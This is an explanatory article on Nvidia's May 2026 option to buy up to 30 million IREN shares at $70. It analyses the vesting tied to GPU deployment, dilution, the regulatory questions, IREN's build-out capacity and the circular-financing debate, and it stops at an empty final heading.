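# Nvidia's option to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70: terms, vesting, dilution and financing

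## IREN, Nvidia and the agreements of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 IREN, an Australian company that builds data centres and rents out the processors inside them, gave the chipmaker Nvidia a five-year option to buy up to 30 million new IREN shares at $70 each. Nvidia bought no shares that day and is not obliged to buy any, so IREN receives money only if Nvidia uses the option, and would receive $2.1 billion if Nvidia bought all 30 million shares. The option becomes usable in stages as Nvidia's chips are deployed at IREN's sites, and is fully usable only once 600,000 are in place. Nvidia would also be overpaying if it used the option while IREN's shares were worth less than $70. They traded at $14.48 in early December 2026 (Sirois, 2026, *Hold IREN Between $11.50 and $17*).

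On the same day, the companies also announced a plan to support up to 5 gigawatts of data centres built to Nvidia's designs and a contract worth about $3.4 billion under which Nvidia rents computing power from IREN. Only the contract commits Nvidia to pay IREN.

### The two companies

IREN began as Iris Energy, a Bitcoin miner. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers around the clock to earn newly issued coins. Their profits depend heavily on cheap electricity, so their most durable assets are their land and grid connections, which AI data centres also need. The Next Web's *NVIDIA takes $2.1bn warrant in IREN* dates the company's turn to AI to 2024 and argues that a shortage of grid connections now holds back new AI sites more than a shortage of capital does, which would explain Nvidia's interest in a former Bitcoin miner.

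IREN is based in Sydney, and its shares trade on Nasdaq. It now sells time on GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI models. It buys the GPUs, installs them in its own buildings and charges customers to use them. The trade press calls such firms "neoclouds" to distinguish them from large general-purpose cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

IREN still got most of its revenue from Bitcoin mining when it made the deal with Nvidia. In the quarter to March 2026, it took in $111.2 million from mining and $33.6 million from its AI cloud business, according to its results for the year to June (IREN, 2026). By the quarter to September, AI cloud revenue had risen to $200 million and Bitcoin revenue had fallen to $28 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. IREN lost $702.6 million in the year to June, after writing down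 $638.8 million of assets, mostly mining machines that it was removing to make room for GPUs.

Its customers include the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity, a frontier AI laboratory that IREN has not named, and Microsoft, which signed a $9.7 billion contract in 2025. IREN serves the Microsoft contract from its campus at Childress, Texas. (The Next Web places it at Sweetwater, a different Texas site; IREN's own filings put it at Childress.)

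Nvidia supplies the GPUs that IREN rents out. In August 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Discloses $20M Settlement With NYDIG, Expands GPU Fleet* (2025), IREN became an Nvidia "Preferred Partner" and bought another 2,400 Nvidia GPUs for about $168 million, bringing its fleet to 10,900. Under the $3.4 billion May contract, Nvidia is also IREN's customer. On 26 May IREN (2026) announced that it would serve this contract with systems bought from the server maker Dell, containing Blackwell chips, a recent generation of Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia therefore pays IREN to use servers that contain Nvidia's own chips. If Nvidia exercises the option, it will also own part of IREN.

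Nvidia has made many similar arrangements. Quartz, citing Barron's, lists positions or options in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, the network-equipment maker Nokia and several component suppliers. Earlier in the same week, Nvidia had obtained the right to invest up to $3.2 billion in the glassmaker Corning. The Next Web suggests that Nvidia has two motives when the partner also buys GPUs. It shares in the growth of its customers, and it gains some influence over how they price and run the capacity built on its chips. The article also warns that Nvidia is now exposed as a shareholder to customers it already depends on for sales. This warning applies less to IREN than to companies whose shares Nvidia has bought, because Nvidia loses no invested money if IREN's share price falls while the option is unused.

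### What each announcement commits the companies to

The 5-gigawatt partnership is the largest of the three agreements but commits the companies to the least. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the industry measures data centres by the power they can draw because power limits how many chips a site can run. In the joint release, NVIDIA (2026) and IREN wrote that they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of infrastructure "over time". The infrastructure would follow DSX, Nvidia's standard design for large AI data centres, and the companies expect future deployments to focus on Sweetwater, a 2-gigawatt campus. The release includes no chip order, timetable or required spending by either side for the 5 gigawatts.

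Five gigawatts is also roughly all the power IREN has secured across its global pipeline, according to the *Form 8-K* (2026) it filed with the US securities regulator that day. Its plans at the time called for 480 megawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026 and 1,210 megawatts in the 2027 expansion. Even if IREN met every target, about three-quarters of the 5 gigawatts would still have to come in 2028 or later. The Next Web calls the partnership a framework rather than a build plan, and the release's use of the verb "intend" supports that reading. The release also warns that its forward-looking statements are "neither promises nor guarantees", but this is weaker evidence because American listed companies attach such warnings to almost everything.

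Under the five-year cloud contract, IREN will supply Nvidia with computing on air-cooled Blackwell GPUs, housed in about 60 megawatts of existing buildings at Childress. Quartz reports that Nvidia wants the capacity for its internal AI work and research. IREN also manages the service, using job-scheduling and cluster-management software that it develops with Mirantis, a software company it agreed to buy that spring and has since acquired. IREN expects the contract to bring in an average of about $0.7 billion a year, roughly equal to the company's total revenue of $707 million in the year to June 2026.

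Under the service contract, IREN must provide the service and Nvidia must pay for it. The payments are revenue for IREN and give Nvidia no shares. IREN has to spend a good deal on buying and installing the GPUs before it can bill for them, and it aimed to start bringing the capacity into service in early 2027. Contracted revenue can be delayed. IREN told investors in August 2026 that it would hand over the last of Microsoft's four halls at Childress by the end of the year. Sirois reports that delivery has since moved to January, after Microsoft asked for changes to the network, and could move to the end of February if suppliers are late. IREN's filing also lists customer terminations and defaults among the risks to its business.

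Nvidia has contracted to pay for 60 megawatts, equal to 1.2% of the 5 gigawatts. The 60 megawatts figure is probably the best single measure of Nvidia's commitment in the announcements.

The option falls between the other two agreements because it commits only IREN to a future share sale. If Nvidia meets the conditions and asks for shares, IREN must issue them at $70, however high the market price has gone. Nvidia may buy all, some or none of them, so IREN could receive anything from nothing to $2.1 billion from the option at its stated terms. Some descriptions of the deal make the investment sound certain. IREN's filing states that "the investment will be made" under a securities purchase agreement, and The Next Web opens its article by reporting that Nvidia "will invest up to $2.1bn". But the filing also gives proceeds of about $2.1 billion "if fully exercised and subject to any regulatory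 limitations", and The Next Web notes that Nvidia decides when, or whether, to invest.

### How an option on new shares works

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price, until a set expiry date. Using the option is called exercising it. Some options can be exercised from the start, while others vest, meaning that parts of them become exercisable as the holder or the company meets agreed conditions.

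Suppose a bakery company has 1,000 shares, trading at $8 each. It gives its oven maker a five-year option to buy 100 new shares at an exercise price of $10. Half the option vests when the bakery has installed ten of the maker's ovens, and the other half when it has installed twenty.

Four years later the bakery has its twenty ovens and its shares trade at $15. The option is now "in the money", meaning the oven maker can use it to buy shares for less than the market price. The oven maker pays the bakery $1,000 for 100 new shares, which brings the total to 1,100. The company was worth $15,000 on the market and has gained $1,000 in cash, so it should be worth about $16,000, or $14.55 a share. The oven maker's shares are worth $1,455, which is $455 more than it paid. That gain comes from the other shareholders, whose 1,000 shares have fallen in value from $15,000 to $14,545. (In real markets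 investors see an exercise coming, and much of that fall happens beforehand.) The bakery has still raised $1,000 that it never has to repay.

If the shares had stayed at $8, the option would have been "out of the money", meaning the oven maker could have bought bakery shares for less on the exchange than from the bakery. It would have let the option lapse, and the bakery would have issued no shares and received no cash, even with all twenty ovens in place. If the shares had reached $15 with only twelve ovens installed, the oven maker could have bought just 50 shares.

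If Nvidia exercises its option, IREN must create new shares and receives $70 for each. Most options that investors trade are bought from other investors on an exchange. When the buyer exercises one, the seller delivers existing shares and keeps the money, so the company receives nothing and its share count doesn't change. Finance textbooks and much of the press call an option like Nvidia's a warrant, while IREN's filing uses the term "investment rights".

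Nvidia's option was out of the money from the first day, because the $70 exercise price was 23% above IREN's last close before the announcement, $56.85. In the 52 weeks to early December 2026, the shares peaked at $70.71, 71 cents above the exercise price. At a share price of $14.48, Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion to exercise the option for 30 million shares that cost about $434 million on the exchange. The price would have to rise almost fivefold to reach $70.

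The option still has value to Nvidia because it runs until 2031, AI shares are volatile, and Nvidia pays nothing to wait. These same factors make it less likely that IREN will receive the money early, even if its shares recover. Suppose they reach $90 in 2028. If Nvidia exercised then, it would tie up $70 a share and risk the price falling back. If it waited, it would keep the cash, earn interest on it, and still have the right to buy at $70 later. IREN pays no dividends, so Nvidia would miss no income in the meantime. Under standard option theory, the holder should therefore wait until close to expiry. Nvidia could still exercise sooner for other reasons, such as wanting the votes that come with shares or wanting to help a partner short of cash.

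Exercising the option would also dilute existing shareholders, meaning that each would own a smaller percentage of the company because it had issued new shares. In the bakery example, someone with 100 of the original 1,000 shares owned 10% before the oven maker exercised its option and 9.1% afterwards.

IREN has also promised future shares through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a set price. On 12 May, five days after the Nvidia announcement, IREN (2026) set the terms of $2.6 billion of these notes, which pay 1% interest a year and fall due in 2033. The filing reproduced by FinancialReports gives a conversion rate of 13.6848 shares for each $1,000 lent, or about $73 a share, which is close to Nvidia's $70. IREN receives the lenders' cash when it issues the notes, but has to repay them if the shares never reach $73. It receives Nvidia's cash only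 if Nvidia exercises its option, and never has to repay it.

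## What the option says and how it vests

IREN announced the option on 7 May 2026, in a bullet point and a footnote in its results release and in brief remarks by its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, on a call with analysts. The number of shares, the price and the five-year life come from the release, and the vesting rule comes from the call. IREN attached only the release to its regulatory filing that day and only a transcript of the call to its filing the next day, so neither filing included the agreement itself. A listed American company normally files a material contract with the periodic report that covers the date of signing, which here is IREN's annual report for the year to June 2026.

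The announcements therefore give the main terms but leave open several details, including one that decides whether IREN would receive any cash at all.

### The published terms

IREN (2026) wrote in the footnote to its release that Nvidia obtained the option in a private placement, under a Securities Purchase Agreement, and that certain events can change the number of shares. IREN's figure of $2.1 billion in gross proceeds equals the price of 30 million shares at $70, so anything Nvidia paid for the option itself was either small or missing from the release.

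The five years would end around 7 May 2031 if they began on the day of the announcement. The start date is slightly uncertain because IREN wrote in the bullet point that it had "issued" the option, but in the footnote that it "has agreed to sell" it. The footnote's wording could mean that the companies completed the transaction later.

A private placement is a sale of securities to a chosen investor without the registration that US law requires for a public offering. Under Rule 144, the usual resale rule, Nvidia would have to hold shares bought this way for six months after paying for them before it could resell them on the exchange, unless IREN registered them for resale sooner. Investors often negotiate "registration rights", which require the company to register the shares. Without such rights, Nvidia would bear six months of price risk on up to $2.1 billion of stock, which is another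 reason for it not to exercise the option when the shares are only slightly above $70.

The adjustment clause probably covers share splits and similar events, as such clauses nearly always do. If IREN split each share into two, an unadjusted option would let Nvidia buy only half as large a stake in the company. The standard adjustment would double the number of shares to 60 million and halve the price per share to $35, leaving the total purchase price at $2.1 billion.

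IREN presented the option as part of the 5-gigawatt partnership. *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised IREN, instead links it to the contract under which IREN rents computing power to Nvidia at Childress. Both descriptions can be true, since the companies announced everything together. But the connection would matter if one agreement ended early, because the option might end with it. It could also affect IREN's reported revenue, because under American accounting rules a company that gives a customer an option to win its business generally has to deduct the option's value from the revenue it reports from that business.

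### The 600,000-GPU condition

Roberts told analysts that Nvidia's rights "only vest as NVIDIA GPU infrastructure is deployed across IREN campuses", and vest fully once IREN has deployed 600,000 GPUs. He added that this ties Nvidia's capital directly to execution. That slightly overstates the link, because Nvidia may still decline to invest however many GPUs IREN installs.

If the option vests evenly, 50 shares vest for each GPU (30 million shares divided by 600,000 GPUs). At $70 a share, Nvidia could buy those 50 shares from IREN for $3,500, which would be payment for stock and not a subsidy on the chip. The 150,000 GPUs in IREN's 2026 programme would cause 7.5 million shares to vest, which Nvidia could buy for $525 million.

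Vesting in proportion to the GPUs installed is an assumption, and Roberts's wording also fits vesting in steps. With two steps of 300,000 GPUs, the whole 2026 programme would vest nothing. With four steps of 150,000, it would vest a quarter of the option, but only once IREN had installed the last chip. The companies could also have assigned more shares to the early or late steps.

The word "deployed" is also imprecise, because it could mean installed, commissioned or accepted by the customer. Later in the same call, Roberts said Nvidia could invest "as we commission GPUs". Installing a GPU means putting it in the building and connecting it. Commissioning means testing the whole system until it works, and the customer may then run its own tests before accepting it. These stages can be months apart. At Horizon 1, the first of the four halls that IREN is building for Microsoft at Childress,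 installation and commissioning were under way in early May, and IREN handed the hall over in August. A gap of that length would matter little in 2028 but could matter a good deal in early 2031, when the option is about to expire.

The announcements also leave open which GPUs count:

- IREN already had GPUs running in May 2026. The agreement may count them or may start from zero.
- A customer might install its own Nvidia GPUs in a building rented from IREN. "Across IREN campuses" suggests that these would count, but Roberts did not address the case.
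- Nvidia will itself rent about 60 megawatts of GPUs at Childress. An analyst from Goldman Sachs asked how many that was, and IREN's chief commercial officer, Kent Draper, replied that the company had not disclosed the number. IREN's other air-cooled sites fit about 410 GPUs to a megawatt, which would make it roughly 25,000. If they count, Nvidia's own rental contract would vest about 1.2 million of its shares.
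- Nvidia has not always counted GPUs the same way. In 2025 it announced its Vera Rubin system as having 144 GPUs per rack, counting each large piece of silicon. It later marketed the rack as having 72, counting the packages that hold two pieces each. IREN's figure of 150,000 counts packages, so the 600,000 probably does as well. If the agreement counted pieces of silicon, IREN would need only half as many packages.

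### Terms that could change what IREN receives

The most important open question is whether Nvidia may use "cashless exercise", which many warrants allow. Suppose IREN's shares reach $100 after the option has fully vested. In an ordinary exercise, Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion for 30 million shares worth $3 billion, a gain of $900 million. In a cashless exercise, it would pay nothing and receive 9 million shares, worth the same $900 million. IREN would issue 21 million fewer shares but raise no money for construction. Cashless exercise would also help Nvidia to sell sooner, because its holding period under Rule 144 would then run from the date it acquired the option. IREN assumes cash exercise when it estimates proceeds of $2.1 billion, but that does not rule out cashless exercise.

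Some options also protect the holder by lowering the exercise price if the company later sells new shares below it. IREN has had an at-the-market programme, under which it sells new shares gradually at market prices, since March 2026, and its shares now trade far below $70. Strong protection could therefore greatly reduce the price Nvidia pays. The announcements show no sign of it. The footnote mentions adjustments to the option, but the proceeds it gives assume the full $70.

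If another company bought IREN when 300,000 GPUs were in place, the agreement might cancel the unvested half of the option, vest it at once, or convert it into an option on the buyer's shares. Immediate vesting would make IREN more expensive to buy at any price above $70 a share. Below $70 it would make no difference, unless the agreement also guaranteed Nvidia a payment for the time left on the option, as some warrants do.

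It is also unclear from the announcements whether Nvidia may sell the option to someone else. Private placement rules restrict such a sale but do not forbid it. A bank that held the option would gain from a higher IREN share price, as Nvidia would, but would have no interest in supplying IREN with chips.

### Which regulators could be involved

IREN said the option is subject to "certain conditions including regulatory", and that "any regulatory limitations" could reduce the proceeds. It did not name a regulator, so the possible regulators listed below are inferences from the law and the deal's structure.

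The rule is most likely the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the American merger control law. It requires an investor to notify the antitrust agencies, and normally wait 30 days, before acquiring more than a set value of a company's voting shares, about $134 million in 2026. Receiving an option does not require notice, but exercising one can. At $70 a share, Nvidia would pass that threshold with about 1.9 million shares, which would vest after 38,000 GPUs if vesting is even. This would fit IREN's wording, since the Act limits how much Nvidia may buy before the agencies clear the purchase.

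Nvidia would struggle to use the main exemptions. One covers purely passive stakes of up to 10%, but Nvidia sells chips to IREN, rents computing from it and is helping to plan its data centres. Another covers foreign companies with few American assets. IREN is incorporated in Australia, but 83% of its non-current assets are in the United States, according to TradingView's summary of IREN's June 2025 annual report.

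Australia also screens foreign investment in its companies. Foreign buyers generally need approval for stakes of 20% or more, far above what 30 million shares would give Nvidia. Lower limits apply to businesses that the government considers important to national security, which can include data centres. The US committee that reviews foreign investment, CFIUS, has no obvious role because Nvidia is American.

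Regulators would probably not block a minority stake of this size, but they could delay it. If Nvidia waited until the option's final months to exercise, it would have to leave time for a review.

### How much power 600,000 GPUs need

In May, IREN planned to run 150,000 GPUs on 480 megawatts by the end of 2026. That is 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling, networking and everything else in the building. At the same rate, 600,000 GPUs would need about 1.9 gigawatts. The option could therefore vest fully when less than two-fifths of the partnership's 5 gigawatts has been built.

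The average combines two types of IREN building that differ widely in power per GPU. The air-cooled halls, most of them converted from Bitcoin mining, account for 180 megawatts and about 74,000 of the 150,000 GPUs, or 2.4 kilowatts per GPU. The four new liquid-cooled halls for Microsoft account for 300 megawatts and the other 76,000 GPUs, or 3.9 kilowatts per GPU. At these rates, IREN would need about 1.5 gigawatts to house all 600,000 GPUs in air-cooled halls, or 2.4 gigawatts in liquid-cooled halls.

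Later GPUs will probably be nearer the higher figure. IREN plans to convert hundreds of megawatts of old mining capacity by the end of 2027. After that it will depend more on new buildings such as those at Sweetwater, which it is designing for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, while the Blackwell chips in the Microsoft halls can draw 1,400.

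A vesting condition counted in GPUs gets harder to meet over time, because newer GPUs need more power and each megawatt can run fewer of them. A newer GPU does far more computing than an older one but counts the same toward vesting. If GPUs installed after 2027 needed 50% more power than those in the Microsoft halls, IREN would need almost 6 megawatts for every thousand GPUs.

### Whether IREN can deploy 600,000 by May 2031

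IREN had about 1,900 Nvidia GPUs at the end of June 2025, according to TradingView. In February 2026 it was aiming for 140,000 by the end of the year. In March it ordered more than 50,000 B300 GPUs, a Blackwell model, and raised the target to 150,000 (IREN, 2026).

IREN reports its recent progress mostly in megawatts and annualised revenue, so the number of GPUs now working has to be estimated. Subtracting the 50,000 new GPUs from the 74,000 planned for air-cooled sites leaves about 24,000 at Prince George in British Columbia, where IREN had received all of its air-cooled GPUs by May. Horizon 1 should hold about a quarter of Microsoft's 76,000 GPUs, or 19,000, which brings the estimated total to 43,000.

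Revenue supports the estimate. IREN valued the Prince George contracts at $0.5 billion a year, and a quarter of Microsoft's payments is a little under $0.5 billion. The total matches the $1 billion of annualised revenue that IREN reported from working capacity in August. Quartr's *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) gives the same figure for November, which suggests that IREN brought little new capacity online in between.

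If the option vests evenly per GPU, 43,000 GPUs would have vested about 7% of it, or less if the agreement excludes GPUs already running in May. The table applies the same calculation to IREN's later targets.

| Stage | GPUs | Shares vested | Cost to Nvidia of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in November 2026 (estimate) | 43,000 | 2.2 million | $151 million |
| 2026 programme complete | 150,000 | 7.5 million | $525 million |
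| 1,210 megawatts complete (estimate) | 380,000 | 19 million | $1.33 billion |
| Full vesting | 600,000 | 30 million | $2.1 billion |

The 2026 programme is running late, partly because the Microsoft halls are delayed. In February, IREN had reported that their construction was on schedule. According to Quartr, IREN now aims to have the contracted 2026 capacity working by the end of January 2027, or possibly the end of February.

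A delay of one or two months is minor for an option with more than four years left. The amount of unfinished work is more worrying. To complete the programme by the end of February, IREN would have to bring about 107,000 GPUs into service in under four months, two and a half times as many as it had working in November. Much of the equipment is probably already on site, because IREN invested $5.1 billion in the September quarter, mainly in AI hardware and data centres, and was already commissioning the second Microsoft hall in August. But hardware waiting for tests may not count as deployed.

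In May IREN planned to add 730 megawatts and reach 1,210 in 2027. About 280 of the added megawatts would be in converted air-cooled halls and 450 in new liquid-cooled halls at Childress and Sweetwater. At the GPU densities of the 2026 programme, the expansion would add about 230,000 GPUs and bring the total to 380,000.

IREN's newer target for the end of 2027, 0.8 gigawatts, probably represents about the same capacity as its earlier target of 1,210 megawatts. The newer figure measures "IT load", the power that reaches the computers, and leaves out cooling and other building needs. The four Microsoft halls have 200 megawatts of IT load within their 300 megawatts, and applying the same two-thirds ratio to 1,210 megawatts gives about 0.8 gigawatts. IREN kept the newer target in November despite the delays.

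If IREN meets it, the rest is fairly easy. The last 220,000 GPUs would need about 870 megawatts at the density of the Microsoft halls, and IREN would have 40 months to build them. That is 260 megawatts a year, about a third of what it plans to add in 2027. If the 2027 expansion finished a full year late, IREN would have to add about 370 megawatts a year, half its planned pace for 2027. If the later GPUs also needed 50% more power, it would have to add about 560 megawatts a year.

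On paper, IREN has the grid connections for this. It energised the first Sweetwater substation on schedule, and expects power at Kiowa, its 1.6-gigawatt site in Oklahoma, to ramp up from 2028. Grid access in Texas is less certain than it was in May, because the state's governor has since ordered an audit of data centres applying to connect. IREN now lists the audit among its risks. The company still has to raise part of the money for its current building programme.

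Full vesting by May 2031 is therefore plausible, even if IREN reaches its 2027 target a year late. IREN would still have to build for several years at a pace it has planned but not yet achieved. The GPU condition is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Nvidia's investment. If demand for AI computing weakened enough to stop IREN well short of 600,000 GPUs, its shares would probably be below $70, and Nvidia would have no reason to exercise even the part of the option that had vested.

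## What supporters and sceptics say about the option

If IREN can probably deploy enough GPUs, whether Nvidia buys shares depends mainly on IREN's share price. Supporters, including IREN's management, argue that the option gives Nvidia a reason to help raise that price. Sceptics reply that Nvidia hasn't promised any money. Some also object to a supplier gaining rights over a customer's shares as the customer installs more of the supplier's products.

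### The case for the option

According to the transcript IREN filed, Daniel Roberts made management's case on the May call with analysts. He said Nvidia's capital was "directly tied to execution" and "not a passive financial investment", and described Nvidia as "a partner who wins as we deliver".

His argument is about Nvidia's incentives. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, who profits whenever the shares rise, Nvidia profits from the option only if IREN has deployed Nvidia chips and its shares trade above $70 before the option expires. Nvidia can do much to bring this about, since it decides which customers get scarce chips first and knows which AI developers need computing power. Capacity's *Nvidia takes $2.1bn stake option in IREN* (2026) similarly argues that being both a customer and a prospective shareholder ties Nvidia's commercial interests to IREN's success.

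Nvidia gains from the option if IREN's shares rise above $70 but loses nothing on it if they fall. An option holder may therefore want a company to take bigger risks than its shareholders would like. Nvidia could also gain nothing from the option even if IREN deploys all 600,000 GPUs, because the shares could still trade below $70, for example if IREN had issued many new ones to pay for the GPUs.

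Supporters also like the exercise price, which was 23% above the market price. FX Leaders' *IREN Surges 7% After Hours on Nvidia's $2.1B Investment* took it as a sign that the shares would rise a long way, and called $70 a medium-term target with "a reputable counterparty backing it". But Nvidia has not agreed to buy at $70, so it is not backing that price. An option that costs little or nothing upfront is worth having at almost any exercise price, so Nvidia's acceptance of $70 is weak evidence of where it expects the shares to go. The premium does help IREN's shareholders more modestly, because if Nvidia buys all 30 million shares, it will pay about $395 million more than at that day's closing price of $56.85.

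Other supporters see the deal as an endorsement of IREN. Barchart (2026) called it a "vote of confidence" that validates IREN's move out of Bitcoin mining, and reported that Brett Knoblauch of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald had repeated his favourable rating of the shares. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised IREN's "scale and infrastructure expertise" in the companies' joint release. The endorsement could help IREN attract customers, obtain chips and borrow money.

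Roberts told analysts that Nvidia was already introducing and referring customers to IREN, and that IREN's staff had spent much of the previous two weeks at Nvidia's offices working out how to serve different kinds of customer. This is first-hand evidence of practical help, but it is less clear how much IREN needed it, because Roberts also said that the market had no idle GPUs and that demand was "highly unlikely to be the constraint".

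On chips, the companies announced no guaranteed supply, and IREN had already been ordering GPUs by the tens of thousands before the deal.

The best evidence on how Nvidia's backing affects borrowing comes from other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave let those companies borrow for data centres at potentially much lower interest rates. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared such deals to asking your parents to co-sign your mortgage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Nvidia's equity also helps neoclouds cover the part of a GPU purchase that lenders usually won't finance.

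An unexercised option doesn't oblige Nvidia to pay IREN's debts if IREN can't, as a co-signer would have to, and it brings in no cash to cover the part that lenders won't finance. Nvidia's choice of IREN as a partner might still reassure a lender, but the cloud contract offers firmer support because it binds Nvidia to pay. IREN had already used a strong customer contract to help finance its spending. According to Roberts, customer prepayments and GPU financing covered 95% of its spending on GPUs for Microsoft, at an average interest rate of about 3%.

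Roberts added that the companies were discussing "other support mechanisms" in case IREN needed them. Nvidia already provides such support to other data centre projects. Parekh cites a tally by The Information of up to $164.5 billion in Nvidia guarantees and other commitments, including agreements to pay landlords if tenants default. Such a guarantee would be much closer than the option to the co-signature Goldberg describes, but the companies announced none for IREN in May.

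### The objection that Nvidia has promised no money

Nvidia can wait until 2031 and then decide not to buy the shares. Trade publications noticed this at once, but mostly presented it as good for Nvidia. BTW Media wrote that the structure limits how much Nvidia risks upfront, and Capacity made the same point about Nvidia's balance sheet. IREN, however, cannot plan its construction around the money because Nvidia may never exercise the option.

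Some news coverage made the investment sound firmer than it was. Kachwala (2026) began the Reuters report *Nvidia to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN* by saying that Nvidia "will invest up to $2.1 billion", and described the five-year right to buy shares later in the article. In September, Jadeja (2026) still referred to "a direct NVIDIA investment commitment" in *Could IREN Become the Next Nvidia-Backed AI Winner?*. That article gave IREN's share price as $46.93, a third below the $70 exercise price.

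The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) included the IREN deal in the more than $40 billion that, by CNBC's count, Nvidia had committed to AI companies that year, but also explained that Nvidia decides when it pays any cash.

The joint release describes "a right to invest up to $2.1 billion", so the overstatement did not come from Nvidia. The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners* (2026) used similar wording for IREN. On the call, Roberts referred more loosely to "the $2.1 billion NVIDIA investment" before explaining how the option vests.

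Sceptics can point to Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI as a precedent. In February 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*, 2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion later that month. The companies reduced the sum because OpenAI had moved away from building its own data centres, according to *Nvidia Has Already Committed $40 Billion To AI Bets This Year* (Market Briefs, 2026).

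Nvidia's OpenAI pledge shows that an "up to" figure from Nvidia can shrink by 70% when a partner's plans change, but also that Nvidia can invest a very large amount without being obliged to. The IREN option is easier to predict because it depends largely on whether IREN's shares rise above $70.

### The objection that Nvidia earns shares by selling chips

Another criticism is that IREN, the buyer of the chips, gave the option to Nvidia, its supplier. The more Nvidia chips IREN deploys, the more shares Nvidia may buy, so Nvidia can profit twice from the same sale. Suppliers that use shares to win business usually give them to the buyer. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI warrants on up to 160 million AMD shares, which vest as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips.

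The reward per chip is small, at least at any share price IREN has reached so far. If the option vests evenly, each GPU lets Nvidia buy 50 shares. At a share price of $100, Nvidia would gain $30 per share, or $1,500 per GPU. IREN paid about $70,000 per GPU in its August 2025 order, so the reward would equal about 2% of the price. IREN's shares would have to reach $210 for the reward to equal 10%. Nvidia already has ample reason to sell IREN as many chips as it can, and the option adds little.

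This arithmetic also weakens the supporters' argument. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell each one to another customer at a similar price, so by choosing IREN it would gain only about the extra $1,500. That might matter when Nvidia is choosing between otherwise similar customers, but it probably wouldn't give IREN much higher priority.

The option in effect adds a small surcharge to Nvidia chips, because it dilutes IREN's shareholders, though only if the shares do well. If the option was tied to the cloud contract, as Davis Polk's notice suggests, IREN can reply that it gave the option to win a customer, much as AMD did. But the parallel is incomplete, because Nvidia's rights grow with the number of its chips that IREN deploys, not with the amount of computing Nvidia rents.

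### The wider dispute over circular financing

These objections are part of a larger argument about what critics call "circular financing", in which a supplier puts money into its customers and they spend it on the supplier's products. Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is, and that the supplier would lose both sales and its investments if the customers failed. They usually compare the deals to those of Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent money to its customers during the dot-com boom.

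The IREN deal drew this criticism within days. Market Briefs, summarising CNBC's reporting, quoted Jordan Klein of the bank Mizuho, who liked Nvidia's investments in its suppliers but called those in AI cloud companies "questionable". Nvidia seemed to him to be paying in advance for purchases of its own products. Matthew Bryson of Wedbush, an investment firm, accepted the word "circular" but thought the strategy could protect Nvidia from competitors if it worked.

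In *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)*, published in Where's Your Ed At, the technology writer Ed Zitron argues that Nvidia's backing lets companies such as IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius borrow tens of billions of dollars to buy its GPUs. In his view, Nvidia gets the benefits of lending to its customers while banks and asset managers carry most of the risk.

The dispute grew over the summer as Nvidia began to support much larger projects. In July Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5% in a morning on news that it might guarantee financing for an OpenAI data centre. In August Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused Nvidia of taking "circular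 spending to biblical proportions", according to Benzinga's *NVDA Downplays 'Circular Financing' Concerns* (2026).

Nvidia rejects the charge. "We see it differently," its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August. Huang has given several reasons:

- Nvidia's money is a small part of what its customers raise. Huang said this about CoreWeave in January and called the charge absurd, according to LongPort's *$2.1 Billion Investment in IREN Expands Data Center "Circle of Friends"*.
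- Someone else pays in the end. "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease," Huang wrote of a data centre in Ohio that Nvidia is backing.
- Young AI companies need tens of billions of dollars but have no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia's support fills a gap. 卞 (2026), in *黄仁勋再斥"循环融资"质疑*, a Chinese report of a television interview, adds that Huang considers the risk low because another customer can use the same equipment if the original one fails.

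Huang's point about reusing equipment concerns Nvidia's possible losses. Critics such as Klein doubt that customers would have bought as many chips without Nvidia's help, and Huang's point is not evidence that they would have.

The charge fits the IREN option poorly. Nvidia has paid IREN nothing for shares under the option, so it has not financed any GPUs. Even if Nvidia exercises the option, it will pay only after IREN has deployed the GPUs that caused the shares to vest. IREN could spend the cash on more Nvidia chips, but by then its shares would probably be above $70 and it could also raise money from other investors.

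The cloud contract is more circular, since IREN has to buy Nvidia chips to serve it. Huang's answer about the Ohio lease doesn't work here, because the customer paying IREN is Nvidia itself. However, Nvidia plans to use the service, and its contract made up only about $0.7 billion, or 23%, of the $3.1 billion in annualised revenue that IREN had under contract in May. The Next Web argues that the criticism is strongest where Nvidia is both a large shareholder and a committed customer, as at CoreWeave. Nvidia is a committed customer of IREN but, so far, only a possible shareholder.

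Huang's argument about small sums is a problem for IREN's supporters. If Nvidia's contribution is small relative to a customer's total spending, the arrangement looks less circular, but the contribution can also pay for less of the construction.

### How IREN's shares reacted

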